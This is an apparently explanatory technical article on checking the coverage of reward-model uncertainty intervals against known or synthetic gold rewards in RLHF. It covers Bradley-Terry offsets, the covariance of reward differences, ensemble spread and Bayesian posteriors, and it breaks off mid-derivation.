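# Checking the coverage of reward-model uncertainty intervals against a known or synthetic gold reward

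## Why reward-model intervals need a known truth to be tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like better. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and pick the better one, which is usually much easier than writing an ideal response. Engineers then fit a *reward model* to these choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats the true reward as a latent quantity that lies behind people's choices and that nobody observes directly.

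A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores will be wrong, and the scores alone don't show which ones. Researchers have therefore built reward models that return an interval with each score. These intervals are hard to check because the data doesn't include the true reward they should contain.

### From comparisons to scores

Nearly all reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as

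$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so it is natural to put the interval around the difference.

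Training minimises the *log-loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the 73% case, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Minimising the average loss over many thousands of comparisons pushes the reward differences towards values that make the recorded choices likely.

### What an interval claims

The most common way to get an interval is to use an *ensemble* of several reward models, or several small output heads on one language model, trained from different random starting points or on different data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, uses the mean of the members' scores as the reward and adds and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation to get the bounds. Suppose five members estimate the difference between A and B as 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. The mean is 1.0 and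 the standard deviation is about 0.38, so an interval of two standard deviations either way runs from 0.24 to 1.76.

A 95% interval has a *nominal coverage* of 95%, which is the share of cases in which such intervals should contain the true reward difference. *Empirical coverage* is the share in which they did contain it in an experiment. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 950 of a 95% method's intervals should contain the true difference. If only 800 do, the method has undercoverage, and if 998 do, it has overcoverage. Overcoverage is the milder fault, but it can come from intervals that are too wide to be useful. An interval from −100 to 100 will contain any plausible reward difference and is useless, so a coverage figure means little without the width of the intervals.

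Developers use these intervals to make decisions. In pessimistic best-of-N selection, a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest lower bound. Suppose response A scores 3.0 and response B scores 2.5, each give or take 0.2. The lower bounds are 2.8 and 2.3, so the system keeps A. If the reward model's real error on A is closer to 1.5, A's lower bound should have been 1.5, and B was the cautious choice. Because the interval was too narrow, the system kept the kind of response that the procedure is meant to reject. Other developers subtract a penalty for uncertainty during reinforcement learning, to keep the language model away from responses that score well by mistake. Active labelling uses the same uncertainty estimates to decide which comparisons to send to annotators, and Liu and colleagues list the variance of the reward difference as a common selection rule.

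Interval errors affect some of these uses more than others. If every interval is too narrow by the same factor, pairs still go to annotators in the same order, and a developer who tunes the size of the penalty will correct for the error without noticing it. Errors cause problems when intervals are too narrow for some responses and about right for others, or when someone takes the 95% literally.

### Accuracy and calibration are different tests

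Accuracy and calibration are much easier to measure on a reward model than coverage, because they need only recorded choices. *Accuracy* is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. *Calibration* is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match how often annotators make each choice. For example, when the model gives a response a 70% chance of being chosen, annotators should choose it about 70% of the time. Neither measurement involves the true reward difference, so a model can do as well as possible on both even if every one of its intervals misses that difference.

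In a small example with 1,000 pairs of responses, A is the response in each pair that the model scores higher. The pairs are of two kinds, which the model cannot distinguish.

| Pairs | True reward difference | Annotators choose A | Predicted difference | "95%" interval | Contains the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.85 | 0.65 to 1.05 | No |
| 500 | 0 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.65 to 1.05 | No |

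A predicted difference of 0.85 corresponds to a 70% chance that an annotator chooses A. Annotators will choose A about 450 times in the first group and 250 times in the second, 700 in all, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The model's accuracy is 70%, and knowing the true rewards would not improve it, because A is the better response in the first group and annotators are equally likely to choose either response in the second. Yet none of the model's intervals contains the true reward difference, so empirical coverage is zero.

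An ensemble can easily get into this state if no member learns the feature that separates the two kinds of pair. All the members will then predict values near 0.85, and their agreement will look like confidence.

The example has the same structure as one in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024), where a model predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. A 50% prediction is calibrated if every scan is truly ambiguous, but also if half the scans show bones that clearly need a cast and the other half show bones that clearly do not.

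The example also passes some stricter calibration tests. RewardUQ tests the bounds themselves by grouping pairs by predicted bound and counting an error when the observed frequency of preference in the group falls below the lower bound or above the upper bound. In the example, the bounds correspond to probabilities of 66% and 74% and the observed frequency is 70%, so the error is zero. Even intervals of zero width would pass if the predictions at their centres were calibrated. RewardUQ reports bound errors below 0.01 for reward models built on two sizes of the Qwen3 language model, but errors that small are compatible with both excellent and terrible coverage. A large error, however, would prove that some of the intervals miss the true value.

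Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, makes the same complaint that ordinary calibration does not show whether a model's uncertainty about its own predictions deserves trust. His "epistemic calibration" checks each distribution of predictions that a model can output separately, so it distinguishes groups of cases that have the same average prediction but different spreads. This is strictly stronger than ordinary calibration, but it still averages over all the inputs that receive the same distribution. In the example, every pair receives the same distribution, so the model also passes this test if the ensemble's average probability is 70%.

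### Why one label is not enough

Two kinds of uncertainty separate an annotator's choice from the true reward difference. *Label noise* is the randomness in the choice itself. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, describes it as the uncertainty that even someone who knew the true probabilities would face. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing those probabilities and should shrink as data accumulate. The Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number and attributes all the randomness to the annotator's choice, so an interval around a reward difference expresses only epistemic uncertainty.

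Real comparisons contain a lot of label noise. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Experts re-judged a sample of these comparisons with careful fact-checking. Two experts agreed 90% of the time when the chatbots were far apart in quality and 79% of the time when the chatbots were closer. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to prompts that have no single right answer.

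More labels on the same pair reduce the noise. If the true probability is 70%, a hundred independent labels will place it between roughly 61% and 79%, which corresponds to a reward difference of roughly 0.4 to 1.3. That is too coarse to judge an interval from 0.65 to 1.05. Ten thousand labels would narrow the difference to within about 0.04, but doing this for a thousand test pairs would take ten million judgements. The result would still be an average over annotators, who, as Liu and colleagues stress, differ in expertise, attention and values.

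Ordinary preference data have one label for each pair of responses to a prompt, recording which response was chosen. An annotator might choose response A over response B whether the true reward difference (A minus B) is 5, 0 or −1. The choice makes some differences more likely than others, which is why a reward model can learn from it, but it doesn't reveal the true difference, so coverage can't be measured directly on such data.

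Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, points out that covering the label is not a meaningful alternative target when labels are noisy. For a pair on which preferences split 70 to 30, the only set of outcomes that reliably contains the next choice is "A or B".

Some methods guarantee coverage whatever the data look like, so their intervals need no coverage test. But Barber's main result is that, when inputs never repeat, such intervals for the label probability stay wide however much data the methods get. If the true probability were 70% everywhere, her lower bound on the average length of a 95% interval would be about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any usefully narrow interval therefore depends on assumptions, such as the Bradley-Terry formula or the idea that similar responses have similar rewards, and we would need a coverage test to find out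 whether those assumptions hold well enough.

Collecting a second label for each pair provides more information. In the example, two independent annotators would agree on 66% of pairs, but if every pair had a 70% probability, they would agree on only 58%. Ahdritz and colleagues base their method on this effect. Two labels per pair would be enough to expose the failure in the table, although they would show only that the true probabilities vary within the group, not which pair has which probability.

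Numerical ratings are another candidate for the known truth. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets aside some rated responses and adjusts the intervals until they contain the desired share of the ratings. The paper defines its goal as covering the "unobserved ground-truth reward", but it calibrates on scores recorded in three public datasets, such as helpfulness ratings. The method therefore guarantees coverage of the next recorded rating, for new cases drawn from the same source. That coverage can be checked and may well be useful, but a rating is noisy and is a different target from the reward behind people's comparisons.

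### Two substitutes for the missing truth

The remaining option is to run an experiment in which the experimenter supplies the truth. The experimenter chooses a *gold reward*, computes its difference for each pair of responses, converts that difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and draws a label at random with that probability. The reward model under test, the *proxy reward model*, learns only from the labels. The experimenter then compares each of its intervals with the corresponding gold difference and counts how many contain it.

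The gold reward can be a known reward function that the experimenter writes down as a formula. Chiang and colleagues use this kind of simulation for their chatbot rankings, noting that coverage "cannot be evaluated on real data". Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) also use one in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. With a formula, the experimenter knows the truth exactly and can generate as many fresh datasets as needed, but the simulated world is far simpler than human preference.

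The alternative is a gold reward model, a trained model that stands in for the annotators and is usually larger than the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one in their 2023 experiments on what happens when a language model optimises a reward model too hard. This approach allows a test with real prompts, real responses and a reward about as complex as the ones developers work with. However, the "truth" is then another model's output, which has errors that the proxy may partly share.

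## Why coverage is checked on reward differences

Both kinds of gold reward give every response a score, but whether the proxy's interval for a single response contains that score means very little. Comparisons carry no information about the overall level of the rewards for a prompt, so a proxy could learn everything possible from the labels and still be 10 points away from the gold reward on every response.

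### Comparisons leave the level open

Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and add to it any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) + c(x) - r(x,B) - c(x) = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference, so it is the same for $r$ and $r'$. The log-loss, the accuracy and the ranking of the responses are the same too. This is called *shift invariance*, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives the same short proof. More data can't distinguish $r$ from $r'$, because every further comparison also has the same probability under both functions.

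If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the offset $c(x)$ is also the only thing that comparisons leave open. Suppose two reward functions give the same probability for every pair. They must then give the same differences, because the logistic function never takes the same value twice. Rearranging $r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ gives

$$r'(x,A) - r(x,A) = r'(x,B) - r(x,B),$$

so the gap between the two functions is the same for every response to the prompt. Reward differences are exactly what unlimited comparisons would determine.

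Whether an interval contains the true reward of a response depends on which offset we choose. The offset cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's, so whether an interval contains the true difference doesn't depend on that choice.

The problem is milder in rankings of players or chatbots, where statisticians often use the formula. Each competitor has a single score, so only one constant is undetermined. It can be fixed by setting one competitor's score to zero or by making all the scores add up to zero. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cites a comparison of the statistical theory under different choices of this kind. A reward model has one undetermined constant per prompt, because annotators don't compare answers to different prompts.

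For the same reason, subtracting one overall average from each ensemble member may not help. Suppose one member scores every answer to a cooking question 3 points high and every answer to a coding question 3 points low, and another member does the reverse. Each member's offsets average zero over the two prompts, so recentring changes nothing. Their scores still differ by 6 points on every response, even though both members give the same reward difference between any two answers to the same question.

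The scores of trained reward models do vary with the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation split of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, this share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models, but about zero for the human helpfulness ratings of the same responses. Each of these figures describes a single model, so we can't tell from them whether the scores of an ensemble's members would move up and down together.

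### The same cancellation in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it has an implicit reward with the same open offset. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible $\pi$ is then

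$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute for a real language model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

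The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels from the difference:

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}.$$

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, drop the term for this reason and guarantee coverage only for centred rewards.

The trained model doesn't depend on the offset either. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so $\pi$ stays the same. An interval around the log-ratio for a single response is therefore an interval around $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$, and there is no reason to expect it to contain a gold reward with a different offset.

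### A worked example

Three members of an ensemble score two responses to one prompt. The standard deviations use the sample formula, which divides by two for three members.

| | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Member 1 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Member 2 | −0.9 | −2.3 | 1.4 |
| Member 3 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mean of members | 2.20 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.15 |

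The members' scores for each response differ widely because member 1 scores everything high on this prompt and member 2 scores everything low. All three still predict that annotators will choose A between 75% and 80% of the time, close to the gold figure of 77%.

Computed directly on the differences, the interval of two standard deviations either way is 1.27 ± 0.31, which contains the gold difference of 1.2. Another method combines the endpoints of the intervals for the single scores, −3.8 to 8.2 for A and −5.4 to 7.2 for B. The lowest possible difference is A's lower end minus B's upper end, and the highest is A's upper end minus B's lower end. This gives 1.27 ± 12.3, which is forty times as wide. *RewardUQ* combines endpoints this way, which is one reason it also trains its ensembles with a penalty that keeps rewards near zero.

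Adding 10 to both gold rewards makes them 12.0 and 10.8. Both single-score intervals now miss the gold reward, so their coverage falls from 100% to zero. But the shift has no observable consequences. The gold difference is still 1.2, so the labels have the same probabilities and a proxy trained on them would learn the same thing.

Offsets can also make a bad method look good. If all three members had predicted a difference near 5, the direct interval would have missed the gold difference by a wide margin, but the endpoint interval would still have contained it. Adding a different random constant to each member's scores could raise the coverage of endpoint intervals without changing the members' predictions about comparisons.

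### What the covariance does

The large spreads cancel in the example because the members' errors on A and B move together. Let $a$ and $b$ be one member's deviations from the ensemble's mean scores for A and B. Its deviation on the difference is $a - b$, and

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab.$$

Averaging over the members gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

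In the example, this is 9.03 + 9.94 − 18.95, or about 0.02. The covariance term removes almost everything.

Someone who keeps only the variances of the single scores has to assume a covariance to calculate the standard deviation of the difference. Assuming zero covariance gives 4.4, when the true value is 0.15. Combining the endpoints of the two single-score intervals assumes the worst case, in which A's error is always the opposite of B's, so the resulting interval can never be narrower than one computed directly from the differences.

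Dropping the covariance makes intervals too wide when the covariance is positive and too narrow when it is negative. If the direct intervals had the right coverage, the shortened formula would overcover in the first case and undercover in the second. We would expect positive covariance when members have different offsets, or when the two responses are alike and each member makes similar mistakes on both.

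The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the members differ in whether they reward length, and A is longer than average and B shorter by the same amount. A member that rewards length scores A too high and B too low. If each score has variance $s^2$, the covariance is $-s^2$ and the difference has variance $4s^2$. The shortened formula gives $2s^2$, so its interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. With normally distributed errors, a 95% interval narrowed by that factor contains the true difference only 83% of the time.

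Centring by itself produces negative covariance. If each member subtracts its average over A and B, its two centred scores are negatives of each other, so a tester who treats them as independent makes the same $\sqrt{2}$ error. When $N$ candidates have independent errors of equal size, ignoring the covariance after centring understates the variance of a difference by a fraction $1/N$, which falls from half for two candidates to 6% for sixteen.

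Many reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers that a language model produces for the prompt and response. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the uncertain weights $\theta$, the variance of one score is $\phi^\top S \phi$. The difference between A and B is $\theta^\top(\phi_A - \phi_B)$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = (\phi_A - \phi_B)^\top S\,(\phi_A - \phi_B).$$

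Multiplying this out gives the earlier formula, with $\phi_A^\top S \phi_B$ as the covariance. A feature that has the same value for both responses, such as the topic of the prompt, becomes zero in $\phi_A - \phi_B$, so uncertainty about its weight, however large, does not affect the comparison. Liu and colleagues similarly note in their survey that fitting such a model is a logistic regression on feature differences, which leaves all other directions of $\theta$ undetermined.

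Uncertainty about offsets can also distort decisions. Suppose pessimistic best-of-N selection subtracts two standard deviations from each response's mean reward, and the response-specific errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for one response and 1.5 for another. The rule should subtract 0.4 from the first and 3.0 from the second, an extra penalty of 2.6 for the less certain response. If the ensemble members also have independent offsets with a standard deviation of 3, the rule subtracts about 6.0 and 6.7, and the extra penalty shrinks to 0.7.

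### Ten reward heads on real data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, reported variances that indicate how much of the spread in a real ensemble comes from offsets. They trained ten scorers on about 50,000 comparisons and ran them on the four parts of RewardBench, a public test set of accepted and rejected responses. For each pair, they computed the variance across scorers of the accepted response's score and of the accepted score minus the rejected one. Scores are on a scale from 1 to 20. The last column below estimates the correlation between the scorers' errors on the two responses, using the mean variances and assuming that scores of rejected responses vary as much as those of accepted ones.

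| Part of RewardBench | Single score: mean | Single score: median | Difference: mean | Difference: median | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 3.81 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 4.53 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 5.14 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 4.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The variance of single scores is about the same everywhere and barely indicates how much the scorers disagree about comparisons. Reasoning has a larger mean variance than Chat on single scores, but its mean variance on differences is 26 times smaller. For the median Reasoning pair, a two-standard-deviation interval on the difference is about ±0.2, while the interval on the accepted response's score is ±4.2.

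The figures in the two columns for differences aren't all zero, as they would be if offsets explained all the disagreement. On Chat, the remaining disagreement is large. The means are also well above the medians, so a minority of pairs accounts for much of it. This remaining disagreement is about preferences, so a coverage test should examine it.

The set-up probably understates that part. The ten reward models are linear heads on one language model, although the paper describes them as independently trained. Banerjee and colleagues trained the language model with a single head, froze the language model, added nine more heads, and trained all ten for another half pass through the data. The heads can differ only in how they weight the same features, whereas separately trained models could also learn different features.

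The training procedure also suggests that the offsets are left over from the heads' starting weights. The heads have no constant term, so their offsets must come from features that the two responses to a prompt share. The Bradley-Terry loss gives no gradient for the weights of features that are always the same within a pair, so those weights would stay close to their starting values.

Variance on differences can be small even when the heads' agreement is not well founded. Under the linear formula, it can be small because the heads have similar weights, or because the two responses have nearly the same features and any head would score them alike. On Reasoning, the heads could also all be wrong in the same way.

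The theory in the same paper explains why training a language model also needs only reward differences. The probabilities of all responses to a prompt always add up to one, so any probability that one response gains must come from others. Moving probability $t$ from B to A changes the expected reward by $t(r_A - r_B)$, so an offset shared by all the rewards cancels. The variance of this change is $t^2\operatorname{Var}(r_A - r_B)$. For a general update, where the vector $d$ lists the change in each response's probability, the variance is $d^\top \Sigma d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rewards.

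The practical version of the method has no estimate of the covariances, so it leaves them out. It subtracts a weighted average reward for the prompt from each score and divides the result by the variance of that score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, assume even in their theory that errors on different responses are independent. On the Reasoning pairs, independence would make the variance of a difference about a hundred times larger than the one they measured. When offsets dominate, the single-score variances will also be similar for all responses to a prompt, so dividing by them mostly weakens the training signal for whole prompts and does little to separate reliable responses from unreliable ones.

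The method still worked in their experiments, which used a different ensemble of twenty heads. With Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the probability of ending up worse than the starting model by a factor of 4 to 14 compared with two baselines. So a variance that includes offsets can be useful for training, though it can't serve as the interval width in a coverage test.

### Choosing an offset

A tester who wants an interval for each response can use a rule to set the offset, as long as they apply the same rule to the gold reward and every ensemble member. Shifting only the ensemble's mean to match the gold reward is not enough, because the members' different offsets would still widen the interval. Here are the three members from the worked example under two common rules.

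| Rule | Gold A | Interval for A | Gold B | Interval for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.0 | 2.20 ± 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.93 ± 6.3 |
| Subtract the score of B | 1.2 | 1.27 ± 0.31 | 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Subtract the mean of A and B | 0.6 | 0.63 ± 0.15 | −0.6 | −0.63 ± 0.15 |

Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response from every reward makes each interval an estimate of how much better a response is than the reference. This convention is the easiest to interpret, but uncertainty about the reference enters every interval. An odd reference, such as an empty answer, could make all the intervals wide even if the ensemble has little uncertainty about the responses that matter. The reference's own interval always has zero width and contains the true difference, zero, so the tester should leave it out of the coverage count.

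Subtracting the mean reward over the candidates shows how much better a response is than the average of the set. This avoids relying on a single reference response, but makes each response's centred reward depend on the other candidates. For example, adding a third candidate with a gold reward of −4 lowers the mean from 1.4 to −0.4 and raises A's centred gold reward from 0.6 to 2.4, even though A's text hasn't changed.

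Subtracting the mean reward under a reference policy avoids this by comparing each response with what a fixed language model would typically write. The mean can't be computed exactly, so the tester estimates it by averaging the scores of sampled responses. Using the same samples for the gold reward and the proxy keeps the comparison exact, because both averages are then taken over the same texts. The choice of reference policy still matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski selected the best 30% of a pool of rated responses after subtracting reference means, using twelve reference responses per prompt from two language models. Keeping only the six from the Qwen model lowered the average helpfulness of the selection by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

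Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the offset during training. They point out that taking the minimum or median of the ensemble members' scores is meaningless if the members have different offsets. So they add a small penalty on $(r(x,A) + r(x,B))^2$ for each training pair, which pulls the two scores towards opposite values. A response's reward then becomes roughly half the difference between its score and the score of the response it was paired with in training.

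The penalty is looser than subtraction because it acts only on the training pairs. On a new prompt, the offset is whatever the network produces. The penalty can also distort the reward differences a little. If A, B and C have all been compared with one another, the three pairwise sums of their rewards can all be zero only when all three rewards are zero, which is a reason to keep the penalty small. Since the penalty applies to the proxy, a tester would still have to shift the gold reward to the same zero point before scoring single responses.

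All these conventions discard or alter differences in score level between prompts, which are sometimes useful. In the same selection experiment, subtracting the reference mean lowered the average helpfulness of the chosen responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was largest for a model trained only on comparisons. Its offsets must have carried some information about which prompts had good answers, even though no comparison required this. The features that separate good answers from bad ones within a prompt probably also help separate them across prompts.

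Checking such information requires ratings, which do constrain the offset. If a model is trained to predict a rating of 3, adding 10 to its output makes it less accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore combine reward models trained on individual ratings without adjusting them. A coverage test on single scores makes sense for these models, but it checks whether the intervals cover the rating.

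### Can a prior fix the offset?

A Bayesian might object that the offset is an ordinary unknown quantity. If the prior on the reward function is proper, meaning that its total probability is one, then the posterior for each single reward is proper too. Each posterior has a well-defined 95% interval, and an experimenter with a gold reward can count how many of these intervals contain the gold value.

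That is true, but the count then depends on the prior in a way that data can't correct. For example, the Bayesian linear head in RewardUQ starts each weight with a normal prior of mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, then updates it using only the feature differences in the training pairs. If a feature is always the same for both responses, say because it marks medical prompts, the variance of its weight stays at $1/\lambda$ however many comparisons are added.

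Suppose the prior standard deviation of that weight is 3, the feature equals 1 on medical prompts, and everything else about the reward is known. The 95% interval for every answer to a medical question is then about ±6 around its centre. If the experimenter draws the gold weight from the same prior, the interval will contain the gold reward in 95% of such experiments, but if they set the gold weight to 10, every interval on medical prompts will miss the gold reward. The labels have the same probabilities in both cases, so the test only checks whether the experimenter's choice of offset suited the prior. Drawing the gold reward from the prior is still a sensible way to check that the software computes the posterior correctly.

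The objection is harder to answer when the model has no feature of that kind. Suppose the reward is a single unknown weight times the length of the response. Comparisons between long and short responses will determine the weight, and the intervals for single rewards will shrink as data accumulate, so the data seem to fix the level of the reward after all.

But the intervals would not be narrow without the assumption that only length affects the reward. A gold reward equal to the same function of length plus 10 on medical prompts would produce exactly the same labels, and the intervals would miss it by 10. The data determined the weight on length but not the offset, which came from the modelling assumption. Intervals on reward differences also depend on assumptions, but more comparisons on the same pairs could, in principle, show that they are wrong.

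## What the different intervals claim to contain

Ensembles, posteriors and conformal methods can all produce an interval labelled "95%", but the label means something different in each case, and some of these intervals aren't meant to contain a reward difference.

### From a spread to a coverage level

In the earlier example of five ensemble members, the interval two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from 0.24 to 1.76, and the interval from the lowest member to the highest runs from 0.6 to 1.6. Neither calculation involves a coverage level. To assign one, we have to assume something about how the true difference relates to the members' estimates.

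The simplest assumption is that the truth is *exchangeable* with the $K$ members. This means that someone who saw all $K+1$ numbers without labels would have no reason to pick out any one of them as the truth. Sort the numbers from lowest to highest. The truth is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places, and it lies outside the members' range only if it comes first or last. Ignoring ties, the range therefore contains the truth with probability

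$$1 - \frac{2}{K+1} = \frac{K-1}{K+1}.$$

This gives 67% for 5 members, 82% for 10 and 90% for 20. A 95% range takes 39 members.

The coverage of an interval that extends a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the members' mean also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the truth and the $K$ members are independent draws from one normal distribution, and $s$ is the members' standard deviation. Then the distance from the members' mean to the truth, divided by $s\sqrt{1+1/K}$, follows a t distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. An interval of two standard deviations either side covers the truth 86% of the time with 5 members and 93% of the time with 20. Reaching 95% with 5 members takes 3.04 standard deviations. In the example, that widens the interval to −0.16 to 2.16, which includes zero, so we can no longer tell from the ensemble which response is better.

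Exchangeability would hold if the members were independent draws from the correct reward posterior, because the true reward would then be one more draw from the same distribution. Members that differ only in their random seeds usually aren't such draws. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B, the true reward difference is 0.85, and 75 of them choose A. A flexible reward model will fit the observed share, which corresponds to a difference of 1.10, whatever seed it starts from, so the members' range has almost no width and excludes the true value. Training each member on its own resample of the 100 labels would help, because the members would then spread around 1.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, roughly the size of the error that label noise causes.

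Suppose each ensemble member's estimate is the truth plus a shared error and an individual error, both normally distributed around zero. The truth is exchangeable with the members' estimates exactly when the two errors have the same standard deviation. In that case, an interval of two sample standard deviations either side of the mean of 5 members covers the truth 86% of the time. If the shared error's standard deviation is twice the individual error's, coverage falls to 62%. The members' spread depends only on their individual errors, so it doesn't indicate which case applies.

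The members of each ensemble in *RewardUQ* train on the same data but start from different weights. The training loss penalises the squared distance between each member's weights and their starting values. Where the comparisons determine a weight, the log-loss outweighs this penalty and the members agree. Elsewhere, they stay near their different starting points. This is sensible behaviour for epistemic uncertainty, but the spread depends on the penalty strength and the scale of the starting weights, both of which the developer chooses. For ensembles of small heads, the penalty strength selected in the parameter search was 0, 0.1 or 1, depending on the language model.

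### Ensembles that mirror disagreement among people

In some ensembles, the spread is meant to represent disagreement among annotators rather than uncertainty about one true reward. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a weighted set of reward functions that reproduces the split in annotators' preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, reward functions with 70% of the total weight should score A higher. An ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared gap between these two shares, averaged over pairs of responses, is at most $\varepsilon$.

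This definition uses only the order of each member's two scores. Seven members with a difference of +0.1 and three with −0.1 satisfy it, and so do seven with +50 and three with −50. The range of the members' differences therefore has no particular relation to the Bradley-Terry difference of 0.85. The range also doesn't shrink to a single value as data accumulate, because a perfectly calibrated ensemble must have members on both sides of zero as long as people disagree. The split doesn't identify individual people's rewards either, since infinitely many mixtures of preferences give the same shares.

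A fairly small ensemble is enough to approximate the share of annotators who prefer A. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and use their reward functions, the share of those functions that rank A higher has variance $p(1-p)/k$, where $p$ is the true share of annotators who prefer A. This variance is at most $1/(4k)$, so 25 reward functions keep the expected squared error at or below 0.01. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions required grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed expected squared error. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known shares.

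Their practical method adds one reward model at a time and trains each on the error left by its predecessors. The members aren't exchangeable even with one another, so the $(K-1)/(K+1)$ formula doesn't apply. They trained ensembles of eight on four datasets with several annotations per pair, three annotated by people and one by model-based scores. On held-out prompts, two to four members were enough to get below the lowest error possible for a single reward model that always gives probability 1 to the response it scores higher. That benchmark is weaker than it may sound, because on a 70–30 split such a model has a squared error of at least 0.09, while a single Bradley-Terry reward difference of 0.85 predicts 70% and has no error.

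A tester could still count coverage for such an ensemble, but a poor result wouldn't be evidence against it, because the right test compares vote shares.

### Posteriors on a linear head

A Bayesian interval does concern one true reward. The easiest case is the linear head introduced earlier, with reward $\theta^\top \phi(x,y)$ and a normal prior on the weights $\theta$ with mean zero and covariance $\lambda^{-1}I$. For training pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The pair adds $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top d_i)$ to the log-loss, and the second derivative of this term is

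$$w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad w_i = \sigma(\theta^\top d_i)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\theta^\top d_i)\bigr).$$

The *Laplace approximation* replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, $\hat\theta$. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior:

$$H = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I.$$

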